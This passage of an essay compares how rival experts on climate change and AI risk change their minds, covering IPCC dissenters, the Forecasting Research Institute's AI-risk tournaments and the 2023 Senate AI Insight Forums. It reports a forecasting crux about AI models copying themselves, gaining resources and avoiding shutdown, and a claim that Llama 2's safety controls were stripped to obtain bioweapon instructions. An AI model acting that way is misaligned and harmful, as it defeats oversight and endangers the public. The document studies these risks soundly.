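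Christy did change his mind about his own data. His and Roy Spencer's satellite measurements of the lower atmosphere showed less warming than models predicted. A competing group, Remote Sensing Systems, suspected an error in the correction for the satellites' drift. Christy sent the group part of his code, and in 2005 it published proof of the mistake, which had distorted the trend in the tropics. He and Spencer corrected their figures and thanked the group in *Science*. This is good evidence of learning from a scientific rival, because Christy gave up a result that had supported his wider view. It happened through shared code and journal articles, outside any IPCC meeting.

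Both sides then worked on a US government report, *Temperature Trends in the Lower Atmosphere*. Christy and a scientist from Remote Sensing Systems wrote its summary with Wigley, Ramaswamy and colleagues, including Benjamin Santer, who defended the models. They concluded in 2006 that the mismatch between surface and atmospheric warming had disappeared at the global scale. However, NOAA (2006), the US agency for oceans and atmosphere, noted that three of the five datasets still lacked the extra warming that models predicted at altitude in the tropics. Most of the team attributed this discrepancy to errors in the data.

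Christy thought the draft sounded too final and offered to put his own version in a footnote under his name. His colleagues refused but softened the sentence a little. The quarrel soon resumed when Christy co-wrote a paper arguing that models and observations disagreed. A fact sheet on the scientists' blog RealClimate (2008) sets out Santer's case that the paper's statistical test was flawed. The two sides had narrowed their dispute from the whole globe to the tropics, but Christy's broader position hardly changed. In a 2007 newspaper article, quoted in DeSmog's *John R. Christy*, he wrote that he saw no proof that humans had caused most of the warming.

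Richard Tol, an economist, left the team drafting the summary of the 2014 report on the effects of climate change for a different reason. He had joined the team as a coordinating lead author of one of the report's chapters, and he stepped down in September 2013. *Stavins and Tol on IPCC WG3* (Curry, 2014) excerpts an essay in which he wrote that early drafts had stressed that many of the worst effects are symptoms of poverty and bad government, but that later drafts dropped this message in favour of reasons for alarm. Tol also complained that the summary played down benefits such as fewer deaths from cold. The IPCC pointed out that he had still taken part in the approval session and agreed to the final wording on his chapter's subject. He could accept individual findings while objecting to the overall picture, because measurements can't settle which of several true statements deserves the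 most prominence.

None of the three gave up their central doubts, which is what the framework would predict. But we know about these dissenters because they complained in public. A doubtful author who was quietly persuaded would have had little reason to testify about it.

### One finding through six reports

The IPCC's position on whether humans are warming the climate has changed much more than the views of these three men.

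| Report | Finding on human influence |
|---|---|
| 1990 | The warming fits model predictions, but natural variation could also explain it |
| 1995 | The balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence |
| 2001 | Greenhouse gases likely caused most of the warming of the past 50 years |
| 2007 | Greenhouse gases very likely caused most of the warming since the mid-20th century |
| 2013 | Humans extremely likely caused more than half of the warming since 1951 |
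| 2021 and 2023 | Humans have unequivocally warmed the climate |

The 1995 finding, which rested on Chapter 8, provoked the fiercest dispute. After governments approved the summary in Madrid that November, Santer, the chapter's lead author, revised the chapter and removed several passages that stressed doubts about the human role. In the *Wall Street Journal*, the physicist Frederick Seitz, who had not worked on the report, accused the chapter's authors of corrupting peer review. Santer and his colleagues replied that they had made the changes in response to comments from scientists and governments, as the procedures required, and that the chapter still discussed the uncertainties at length. Under the current rules, authors may change an accepted chapter only to make small corrections or to make it consistent with the summary, and they must list the changes in writing.

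Lindzen objected on scientific grounds. In his 1997 *Statement Concerning Global Warming*, he argued that the IPCC's finding assumed that models reproduce natural variability correctly, although they handled known patterns such as El Niño badly. If models underestimate how much the climate varies naturally, scientists will blame humans for warming that would have happened anyway. He repeated this objection to the Senate in 2001, although the IPCC had by then strengthened its finding.

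The wording can also change within weeks without any author needing to change their mind. Lindzen quoted a draft of the 2001 summary that called greenhouse gases a "substantial contributor" to the warming. After the approval session in Shanghai, the text said that they had likely caused most of it. The final version is stronger, but it also gives a probability that critics can challenge.

New evidence probably explains most of the shift over the decades. Temperatures kept rising, researchers corrected the satellite data, and studies of where and at what altitudes warming occurred made natural causes harder to defend. Authors had to assess this literature whatever their earlier beliefs. Turnover among authors could also have contributed. If six of ten authors put the probability of a human cause at 90% and four put it at 50%, the average is 74%. If four people who also say 90% replace the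 four who said 50%, the average rises to 90% without anyone changing their mind.

Christy claims that governments came to nominate only scientists who shared their outlook. He gives no figures, and the IPCC's rules call for a range of views. But the IPCC has never published a survey of what its authors believed before and after they served, so readers cannot tell from its reports how many were persuaded.

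### What a consensus leaves out

A report that many people have to agree on may omit whatever they cannot agree on. The climate scientist Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues made this argument in a 2007 *Science* article, which Grist's *Climate change the limits of consensus* quotes at length. In its summary that year, the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100. The range left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and West Antarctica into the sea, because models could not yet simulate it. As a result, the top of the range was lower than in the 2001 report, just as observations were giving scientists more reason to worry about the ice. West Antarctica alone holds enough ice to raise the sea by about five metres.

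Oppenheimer and his colleagues compared this to assessments of the ozone layer, which had played down some poorly understood chemical reactions until 1985. That year, scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica, which those reactions turned out to explain. Oppenheimer's group recommended asking experts directly for their estimates where models fail, and having small teams, perhaps in competition, write short reports on particular dangers.

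Solomon and colleagues (2008), who had led the 2007 report, rejected the criticism as misleading in *A closer look at the IPCC report*, because the summary had warned in words that the ice sheets might add more to sea-level rise. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2008) answered in *Response* that readers remember a number in a prominent table and ignore the qualification beside it. Their objection was fair, since people often quoted the 59 centimetres as the maximum without the qualification. RealClimate (2010) later listed several assessments that put the possible rise above one metre.

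Defenders of the IPCC can reply that its later procedures largely met the objection. Authors must now describe competing views that have significant scientific support, and governments revised the rules in 2011 after an outside review. The 2021 report gave a likely range for sea level and added, partly from expert judgement, that a rise approaching two metres by 2100 was possible with very high emissions. That is close to what Oppenheimer and his colleagues wanted. Readers can see a danger that many authors consider improbable, but not which authors take it seriously. The rules also don't provide a footnote for a lone dissenter like Christy.

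Lindzen and Christy thought consensus exaggerated the dangers of climate change, while Oppenheimer thought it hid the worst of them. Both complaints can be right, since they may apply to different sentences in the agreed text. Either way, that text is a poor guide to what individual authors believe.

### Did the panel move governments more than opponents?

The IPCC's history broadly fits the hypothesis that technical information can sway policy brokers even when opponents remain unconvinced. Oppenheimer and his colleagues credit the 1990 report with helping start negotiations on the UN climate convention, and the 1995 report with contributing to the Kyoto Protocol, the treaty that set emission limits for rich countries. They were close to the process and may overrate its influence, but governments signed both treaties while Lindzen and Christy still had doubts.

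Senators reacted very differently to the same report at the 2001 Senate hearing. John McCain, a Republican who had already held several hearings on climate, noted its finding that countries could make about half of the targeted emission cuts at a net economic benefit. He said this "sounds like the basis for action to me", and two years later he co-sponsored a bill to cap emissions. Chuck Hagel, a Republican opponent of Kyoto, dismissed the summaries as political documents. Larry Craig, another opponent, called much of the underlying science relatively sound but wanted the US National Academy of Sciences to check the conclusions. McCain behaved as the framework predicts a broker would. But he was interested in the subject before the report came out, so the hearing cannot show how much the report influenced his position.

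Governments may also change their positions without learning. A delegation that has approved every sentence of a summary will find it awkward to dispute the science at the next round of treaty talks, whether or not its officials believe the text. This useful constraint may be the best argument for an approval process that frustrates so many scientists.

### Climate and AI as subjects for assessment

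An AI panel could copy much of the IPCC's method. It could publish drafts with reviewers' comments, use fixed terms for probability, and let governments negotiate a short summary while scientists keep control of the chapters. It could also improve on the IPCC by barring authors from judging their own work and by printing signed dissents.

The evidence behind climate science is harder to copy. Climate scientists have thermometer readings from the 19th century onwards and satellite records from the late 1970s. The physical system they study does not react to their reports, although human emissions may. When Christy and his rivals disagreed about the atmosphere, they could examine the same satellite data and find the error. AI researchers have only a few years of measurements on systems like today's, and developers replace those systems within months. A full IPCC assessment takes more than five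 years. If an AI assessment took that long, most of the models in its early drafts would be obsolete by the time it was finished.

The companies under assessment also own much of the AI evidence. They decide who may examine an unreleased model and which of their test results to publish. Climate science has had milder versions of this problem. Christy complained that colleagues on the 2006 US report refused to release averages from their climate models, although the authors had to publish all their observations. But outsiders can measure the atmosphere without an oil company's permission.

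Climate change and AI risk also differ in what experts can observe. The IPCC became confident about the human role in warming by explaining warming that had already happened. Nobody has observed an AI system permanently escape human control, so there is no comparable event to explain. The risk of losing control of AI is more like the risk of an ice sheet collapsing. Models of collapse are weak, the damage could be enormous, and assessors have had to ask experts for their own probabilities.

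## Forecasting experiments with AI risk sceptics and worried experts

Forecasting researchers have come closest to a controlled test of whether rival camps on AI risk learn from each other. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit co-founded by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, has twice brought together people who disagree about AI. It recorded how likely they thought a disaster was, let them argue for weeks or months, and then recorded their final forecasts. The initial forecasts provide a baseline that studies of policy forums rarely have. However, neither experiment had a comparison group, and the second coincided with a burst of AI news.

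### The 2022 tournament

The institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to a post Hadshar wrote with the institute, 169 forecasters went through four stages of deliberation about threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. Some participants were experts in one of these fields, and others were superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about political events less than two years away. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts.

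The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

The two groups often agreed about the near future. The Forecasting Research Institute reviewed 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall, so a sceptic could not decide which group to defer to by comparing their records. The review also found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. For example, the experts expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and the superforecasters expected it in 2035, but AI systems reached that standard in 2025.

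Some readers blamed the lack of agreement on the tournament's design. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before, and that a couple of months was too little time to absorb them while also discussing a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, who took part, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. The institute designed its second experiment partly to test whether better conditions would produce more agreement.

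### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an adversarial collaboration that ran through April and May 2023. The organisers recruited nine superforecasters and two domain experts as sceptics, all of whom had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The eleven members of the "concerned" group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well, and the organisers expected them to put the risk above 10%. The organisers began their search for this group with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. For both groups, they looked for people who would collaborate well.

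Every participant estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Such a catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the world economy below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years.

Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. The pair summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. Between calls, participants argued on an online forum, where moderators stepped in if an exchange became combative. The sceptics also read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this century may be the most important in history, and most of them attended question sessions with AI risk experts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

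The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The gap between the medians shrank by about a fifth, from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group lowered its forecast. The sceptics moved less even though they spent more than twice as many hours on the other side's arguments, which suggests that time spent on those arguments was not what changed minds.

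The individual forecasts suggest that discussion had even less effect than the medians imply. The concerned group had eleven members, so its median was the sixth-highest forecast, which came from the same participant before and after the discussion. That participant went from 25% to 20% because others had taken AI risk more seriously in recent months than the participant had expected. If this participant had not changed their forecast, the group's median would still have been 25%.

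Six of the eleven concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six credited the response of policymakers and the public to AI, which had intensified after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Their reductions made up 38 of the 55 percentage points by which the group's individual forecasts fell in total. One of them went from 60% to 30%, citing a shift in public awareness. Another had also thought harder about regulation during the project, so news may not explain the whole change.

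Discussion did change a few people's forecasts. The most worried participant went down from 65% to 55% after forum debates and crux questions drew attention to futures in which AI takes control but humans survive. An extreme sceptic, who had started at one in a hundred million, said on a call that there was perhaps an even chance of changing this forecast within seven years, almost certainly upwards. The sceptic then realised that anyone who expects future evidence to raise their estimate should raise it now, and did so.

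Another sceptic's forecasts show why a change of mind should count as learning only if it lasts. The sceptic started at 3% and went higher after discussing instrumental convergence, the idea that gaining resources and avoiding shutdown would be useful to AI systems with very different goals. After the project formally ended, they thought about it further and lowered their forecast to 2%, partly because they expected regulation to slow AI down.

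### Understanding without agreement

The sceptics and the concerned group disagreed despite mostly understanding each other's arguments. In a final survey, participants listed the best arguments on both sides, and their summaries of the opposing case mostly matched what their opponents had written. The concerned participants knew that sceptics thought extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is difficult, and that theoretical arguments deserve little weight without real examples. The sceptics knew that their opponents pointed to rapid progress, the unsolved problem of controlling advanced AI, and companies' incentives to be careless.

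Summarising an argument is a modest test of understanding, and some participants still complained that the other side had misunderstood them. Seven of the eleven sceptics were satisfied with the concerned group, and six of the eleven concerned participants were satisfied with the sceptics. But the gap between the groups stayed wide even though the devil shift was weak, so it is hard to blame the disagreement on ignorance or contempt.

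Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the disagreement between the sceptics and the concerned participants to different starting points. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that a species that has lasted hundreds of thousands of years would die out within decades. The concerned participants thought it stranger to assume that humans would survive alongside something smarter, given how many large mammals died out after humans arrived. Forecasters cannot settle this difference by exchanging facts about current AI systems.

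### The arithmetic of a crux

In the adversarial collaborations that Isch and colleagues studied, scientists could run an experiment together and see whose prediction was right. Nobody can do that with a catastrophe in 2100, so the participants looked for events by 2030 that would change their forecasts, and the following years would serve as the experiment. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas. Participants spent around ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four others, one of which concerned economic growth by 2070.

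For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and what they would think of the risk if it happened. The researchers then calculated what they should think if it did not, since the two possibilities must average out to the person's current forecast:

*P*(catastrophe) = *P*(event) × *P*(catastrophe if event) + *P*(no event) × *P*(catastrophe if no event)

The best crux concerned METR, then called ARC Evals, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Participants estimated the chance that METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. Some version of this question was the most promising way to reduce disagreement for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant.

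Rosenberg and colleagues work through the pair with the median result, a sceptic (alias Blake) and a concerned participant (alias Yael).

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk if testers find the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |
| Chance that testers find them | 15% | 31.5% | |

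To get the expected gap, the researchers needed one probability for the event. They took the geometric mean of the pair's odds, which gives 22.2%. Weighting the two possible gaps by this figure gives

0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points.

The published figure is slightly lower, at 21.48 points. The researchers measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale, expected it to fall by 5.35% on that scale, and then reduced the original 22.7 points by that percentage. By either method, the best question that 22 people found in eight weeks would reduce the disagreement by only about one point on average.

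If testers found the abilities, Blake and Yael would both become more worried, but Yael's forecast would rise much further, widening the gap to 30 points. Their forecasts would move closer only if testers found nothing, because Yael would then be less worried. A dramatic demonstration could therefore make both sides more worried and still widen their disagreement. Other pairs would react differently. The median sceptic would go from 0.1% to 1% if testers found the abilities, but gave that discovery only a 1% chance of happening. Some concerned participants would find such a discovery reassuring, since it would show that the tests worked.

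The averaging rule also limits how much anyone can expect to learn. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk at 0.1% and thinks some discovery would raise it to 1%. The sceptic can give that discovery at most a 10% chance, because a 10% chance of a 1% risk already accounts for the full 0.1%. Someone who is nearly certain must therefore expect large changes of mind to be rare, however open-minded they are.

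Some popular topics were useless as cruxes. The median member of each group would not change their risk estimate on learning whether the US economy grew by 4% a year until 2030, or whether the US government required testing before companies released AI systems. For each group, the most informative question about events by 2030 was whether people like them would change their minds. Concerned participants would be much less worried if several prominent alignment researchers, who study how to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend, halved their estimates of the risk, but the median sceptic's view would not change. Sceptics would respond most if superforecasters became more worried, which would matter less to the concerned group.

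This is a problem for the hypothesis about professionalized forums, because the hypothesis assumes that professionals from rival coalitions share standards for judging evidence. The moderators could enforce courtesy and careful summaries, but they could not make superforecasters respect long theoretical arguments or safety researchers trust historical averages.

### Closer over a thousand years

At a participant's suggestion, the organisers also surveyed both groups about a wider range of bad outcomes over a much longer period. These included extinction, AI halving the human population, and AI making life miserable for most people. The two groups gave much closer answers to these questions.

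| When one of these outcomes first occurs | Sceptics' median | Concerned median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 70% | 60% |

The sceptics saw about a 30% chance that AI would eventually go badly wrong, against 40% for the concerned group. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics expected a long delay because they thought some important tasks would still need people, robots would lag behind software, and society might choose not to deploy powerful systems widely.

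The two groups still disagreed about this century. When the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity before 2100, which would leave billions alive, the sceptics' median was 1% and the worried experts' was 32%. The thousand-year result is also not evidence of learning, because the organisers did not ask the same questions at the start and the participants may have held these views all along. The survey did show that a dispute apparently about whether AI is dangerous was largely about when it would become dangerous, and a forum can usefully establish that without changing anyone's mind.

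### How good a test of the framework is it?

The framework would have predicted the small change in the main forecast, because the probability of an existential catastrophe is close to a policy core belief. But a theory that forums never change anyone's mind would have predicted the same result. Distinguishing the two theories requires looking at secondary beliefs, such as whether testers will find a particular ability by 2030.

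The organisers asked participants three of the short-term questions twice, first for a ten-minute forecast and later, with slightly different wording, for an hour-long one. The median forecasts are given below.

| Event by 2030 | First: sceptics | First: concerned | Second: sceptics | Second: concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 40% | 1% | 25% |
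| AI causes two disasters, the second larger than the first | 0.2% | 9% | 0.25% | 5% |
| The US adopts several of 12 listed AI policies | 15% | 65% | 50% | 36% |

The gap between the groups shrank on all three questions, and by a larger proportion than on the main forecast. It fell from 39 points to 24 on the first question. On the third, the sceptics ended up more optimistic about regulation than the concerned group, even though the second version required five policies instead of four. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith would expect this pattern.

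It is weak evidence, though. People who spend an hour on a question may give a more moderate answer than they would after ten minutes, whether or not they have listened to an opponent. The organisers also chose the most promising questions for a second round, and gaps that look large partly by chance tend to shrink when someone measures them again. The answers were unstable in other ways too. The median concerned participant's estimate of the risk of catastrophe if the two disasters happened was 37% after ten minutes and 17% after an hour.

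The participants are also an imperfect match for rival coalitions. Advocacy coalitions coordinate to influence policy, but superforecasters as a group do not. They share a method and a professional reputation, but no programme for AI. The concerned group looks more like part of a coalition, since its members were referred through the funder and the effective altruism movement, a network that has done much to promote work on catastrophic AI risk. But referral makes them a poor sample of everyone who worries about AI. The organisers also sorted people by their forecasts of extinction, so the groups do not reflect the dispute between the AI ethics and catastrophic-risk camps.

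Some of the sceptics may not have opposed the concerned group on policy. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another thought governments should respond in the same way whether the chance of AI killing 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%. People who disagree this much about the danger can still support the same law, and a forum could help them cooperate without narrowing the gap in their forecasts.

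In other respects the conditions were unusually favourable. Participants had time, pay, moderators and anonymity in the published results, and the organisers had selected them partly for their willingness to collaborate. Senators and company executives have none of these advantages when they discuss AI in front of colleagues or competitors. The lack of a large change is therefore more informative about political forums than a large change would have been, although with eleven people on each side the experiment cannot rule out a moderate effect.

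### Do events change more minds than dialogue?

The reasons participants gave in 2023 suggest that news changed minds more than argument did, at least in the concerned group. Concerned forecasters often said that particular AI policies would hardly affect their estimate of the risk, yet some lowered it substantially within weeks because policymakers had begun to pay attention. People may be poor judges of what will change their minds, which would make any forecast of how far resolving a crux will shift their views less reliable.

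Later surveys show how quickly expert forecasts can become outdated. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel questions AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, industry leaders and superforecasters every month, so its members can revise their views without attending a forum. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers the panel's survey of November and December 2025. Panelists predicted the best score any AI would achieve on a set of very hard programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

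A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, of which the new model solved five. Earlier models had solved three between them, though none had solved more than one, so AI as a whole had advanced less than the score implied. The result also shows only that the median forecast was wrong. Finding out whether the experts learned from the mistake would require comparing their answers to the same question before and after the result.

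Even when events change people's minds, they do not necessarily reduce the disagreement between rivals. If everyone comes to expect powerful AI sooner, the gap between their estimates of the danger can stay the same or grow, as it would for Blake and Yael after an alarming test result.

Events may still not have their full effect on beliefs without some dialogue, because two people who have agreed in advance what a result would mean will find it harder to explain it away. This is the best argument for looking for cruxes, even if doing so changes beliefs only slightly at first.

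Most of the 2023 questions will not resolve until 2030, but an early breakthrough could resolve some sooner. The sceptics gave a 20% chance, and the concerned group 10%, that by 2030 AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of the unsolved problems on David Hilbert's list, or one of the Millennium Prize problems. The project's rules leave it to a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers to decide whether AI identified the key pieces of the solution.

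Neither side had expected the main dispute to change much if an AI solved a great mathematical problem. The median sceptic put the risk of catastrophe at 0.12% if this happened and 0.10% if it did not. The concerned group's medians were 20% and about 24%, so if anything they expected a breakthrough to make them slightly less worried. By the researchers' measure, learning the answer would slightly increase disagreement between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant. The METR question was more promising, but it reduces disagreement mainly if testers find nothing, and nobody can establish that before the end of 2030. Meanwhile, the institute could ask the same 22 people for their forecasts again and see whether AI progress since 2023 has changed their views as they predicted.

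## The US Senate AI Insight Forums and California's expert working group

The sceptics and worried experts in the 2023 forecasting project argued for eight weeks and mostly kept their views. That autumn, US senators looked for agreement among executives, scientists and campaigners in sessions that mostly lasted two or three hours. Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic majority leader, hosted these AI Insight Forums with his fellow Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. A year later, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill and asked a small group of academics what the state should do instead. Congress has not passed the broad AI law that Schumer wanted, but California legislators wrote much of the academics' advice into law within months.

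### Nine sessions behind closed doors

Schumer announced the forums in June 2023, saying that ordinary committee hearings were not enough for AI. In 2024 the four hosts, as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, published a policy roadmap, *Driving the U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, which lists the participants in each session.

| Date in 2023 | Topic | Names listed |
|---|---|---|
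| September 13 | Opening session | 31 |
| October 24 | Innovation | 21 |
| November 1 | Workforce | 15 |
| November 1 | High-impact uses, such as lending and health care | 16 |
| November 8 | Elections and democracy | 18 |
| November 8 | Privacy and liability | 16 |
| November 29 | Transparency, explainability and copyright | 19 |
| December 6 | Long-term risks and "doomsday scenarios" | 17 |
| December 6 | National security | 21 |

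The first list appears to include colleagues who accompanied the main speakers, since Senator Heinrich's office counted 22 experts that day (*Heinrich Convenes First Bipartisan Senate AI Insight Forum*). Using 22 makes the total 165, the figure given in Lazzaro's *2023's most pleasant surprise* (2023). Only five people appear on two lists and nobody appears on three, so hardly anyone could consider an opponent's argument between forums and return to it.

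The opening session lasted six hours, but the later ones were much shorter. Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*, reports that the fourth session had 16 participants and lasted two hours, an average of seven and a half minutes each if the senators did not speak. Most participants in the later sessions also submitted written statements. Schumer's office published nearly all the statements from the session on risk, including some by people on opposite sides, in *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*.

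The hosts closed the Senate forums to the press and the public. More than 60 senators came to the first session, but Elizabeth Warren complained that senators could not ask questions that morning, according to a Washington Post report in the Press Herald. Mike Capps, a software executive who spoke at the seventh session, defended the closed format. He told Lazzaro that nobody was trying to create a partisan moment for television, and that about 80 congressional staff members were taking notes.

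Critics also thought that technology companies had too much influence. The Daily Beast's *Congress Is Blowing It When It Comes to AI Regulation* counted 13 technology chief executives among the 22 people on the first guest list. The balance improved later, and by the sixth session Miller had counted 44 participants from industry, nearly 40 from civil society and 14 from universities. But the national security session had only two civil-liberties groups and one union among its 21 participants.

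### When opponents met

At the first session, Schumer asked whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and everyone raised a hand. He told reporters afterwards that "everyone learned from everybody else" (*Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*). The show of hands is poor evidence of learning, because nobody recorded how participants would have answered beforehand. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had arrived with a speech agreeing that Congress should support innovation and safeguards (*Mark Zuckerberg’s Remarks at AI Forum*, posted by Meta). The question was also so broad that someone who wanted a few light rules and someone who wanted a licensing agency could both answer yes.

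The sharpest known exchange came later that day. Tristan Harris, who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns against harmful technology, criticised Meta for letting anyone download its Llama 2 model. He said his team had removed the model's safety controls with $800 and a few hours' work, and that the model had then given them instructions for making a biological weapon. Zuckerberg replied that anyone could find such information on the internet. Accounts of the mood differ. In Benzinga's *Zuckerberg's Takedown of Meta AI Bioweapon Access Claims*, which repeats a Politico report, an unnamed official recalled that Harris's claim fell flat and the room laughed.

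Harris and Zuckerberg were arguing about a secondary belief that researchers could have tested. They could have given novices the same planning task, let half use the model and half only a search engine, and asked specialists to grade the results. The forum had no means of doing this. Zuckerberg later became more cautious about open models, writing in July 2025 that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. By then he was discussing superintelligence, and Meta had commercial reasons to keep its best models to itself, so there is little reason to credit Harris with the change.

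Participants in the second session disagreed about whether a new federal agency should license AI. VentureBeat's *Insiders say latest closed-door Senate AI meeting was encouraging* reports that one participant, the technology executive Evan Smith, was pleased to hear "pretty firm and persuasive objections" to the idea. But Smith already considered the idea extreme, so the objections had not changed his mind.

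Opponents moved closer over digital copies of actors. At the seventh session, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported the NO FAKES Act, a draft bill to give people a federal right over replicas of their voice and likeness. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the studios, thought the draft threatened free speech, but its lawyer said it was working with the sponsors' staff to improve it. The association endorsed the bill when senators formally introduced it in July 2024. The sponsors had changed the text by then, so the studios could support it without changing their opinion of the earlier draft.

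### Thirty seconds on doomsday

The forums came closest to a debate between the camps in their eighth session. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell fear that people could lose control of advanced AI, as does Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They met Andrew Ng and Martin Casado, investors who consider such fears overblown, and Janet Haven, whose research institute, Data & Society, focuses on AI's present effects on workers and civil rights.

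Schumer opened by giving each participant up to 30 seconds to state their "p(doom)" and "p(hope)", the probabilities that artificial general intelligence would turn out terribly or well. Bourgon's p(doom) was in the double digits, and several people said zero. Russell rejected the question because he thought the outcome depended on what people decided to do. He told Miller that those who said zero were almost exactly the people with a financial interest, and that he was disappointed by how much people's interests determined their beliefs.

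Russell may have been right about his opponents' motives, but people seldom learn from someone whose opinion they attribute to money. The question was also poorly suited to learning, because it asked for a policy core belief and participants had to answer in front of senators and competitors. Still, 17 answers of 30 seconds each take less than nine minutes, so Schumer could have asked again at the end to get a crude measure of whether two hours of discussion had changed anything.

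According to the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, the participants varied greatly in how much they worried about catastrophe but agreed on the need for more research, including standard baselines for assessing risk. Neither side concedes much by agreeing to this. Several participants also argued that dealing with existing harms would create the institutions needed for later ones. That argument could help bring the camps together, but the working group did not report whether it persuaded anyone from the catastrophic-risk camp.

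### The same people in 2024

The hosts published their roadmap on May 15, 2024. In *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation*, Miller and Hendrix (2024) collected reactions to it, several from people who had spoken at the forums. Comparing the speakers' reactions with what they had told Miller in 2023 gives a rough idea of whether they had changed their minds.

| Participant | Late 2023 | May 2024 |
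|---|---|---|
| Suresh Venkatasubramanian, computer scientist | Thought that shared rules made sense and that the rest was a question of degree | Called the forums skewed and the roadmap disappointing |
| Damon Hewitt, civil rights lawyer | Wanted tests of AI tools before and after their release | Wanted the same tests |
| Chris Lewis, consumer advocate | Wanted a privacy law and an expert digital regulator | Welcomed the support for a privacy law and still wanted the regulator |
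| Hodan Omaar, policy analyst | Compared AI doom to other hypothetical, unproven risks | Praised the roadmap for giving priority to innovation |

Venkatasubramanian had become more critical of the process, but none of the four reported a new belief about AI. The comparison could easily miss a small concession, though, because people who send a statement to a news site usually want to influence the next decision and rarely use it to admit that an opponent was right.

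In the summer of 2024, California legislators were considering SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophes caused by the largest AI models. Of the participants in the eighth session, Bengio and Russell supported it, while Ng opposed it, as did Casado's firm, Andreessen Horowitz. These positions were predictable from their views before the forum. The participants may have changed their minds about narrower questions, but no public record shows it.

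### What the senators took from the forums

Some senators said they had learned a great deal. Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, told reporters that she had expected "a nothingburger" from the first session but had found it extremely helpful. Young said in November that he had expected more disagreement about the role of government, so he had changed his mind about other people's opinions. Neither senator named a claim about AI that they had come to accept or reject. Attendance also fell sharply. According to Miller, only two senators besides the hosts came to any part of the session on risk.

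The roadmap's most concrete proposal was to spend at least $32 billion a year on non-defence AI innovation. The figure came from the National Security Commission on AI, a federal advisory body that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired until 2021. He attended two of the forums, as did Ylli Bajraktari, the commission's former executive director. Schumer said someone had mentioned the $32 billion at the first session, and the hosts reported that everyone at the second supported the commission's spending levels. The forums helped build support for an existing proposal, which can happen without anyone changing their mind.

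The senators were vaguer about regulation. Some experts had suggested regulating AI systems according to the computing power used to train them, and others according to how people use them. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group encouraged committees to consider a third approach, based on what a system can do. This could be a sign of learning by brokers, because it avoids an objection to each of the other two. A computing threshold can miss a small but dangerous model, and a general-purpose model has too many uses to list. But the senators did not publish their earlier preferences, and they may have chosen the third approach as a compromise.

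Discrimination received less attention. The senators acknowledged only that "some have concerns about the potential for disparate impact", meaning that AI could harm some groups more than others. The law professor Spencer Overton told Miller and Hendrix that the word "bias" appears three times in the roadmap, including twice in the appendix. The senators had heard experts describe concrete cases at the fourth and fifth sessions. They may have found the experts' argument unconvincing, or the Democrats may have accepted weak wording to keep the Republicans' support.

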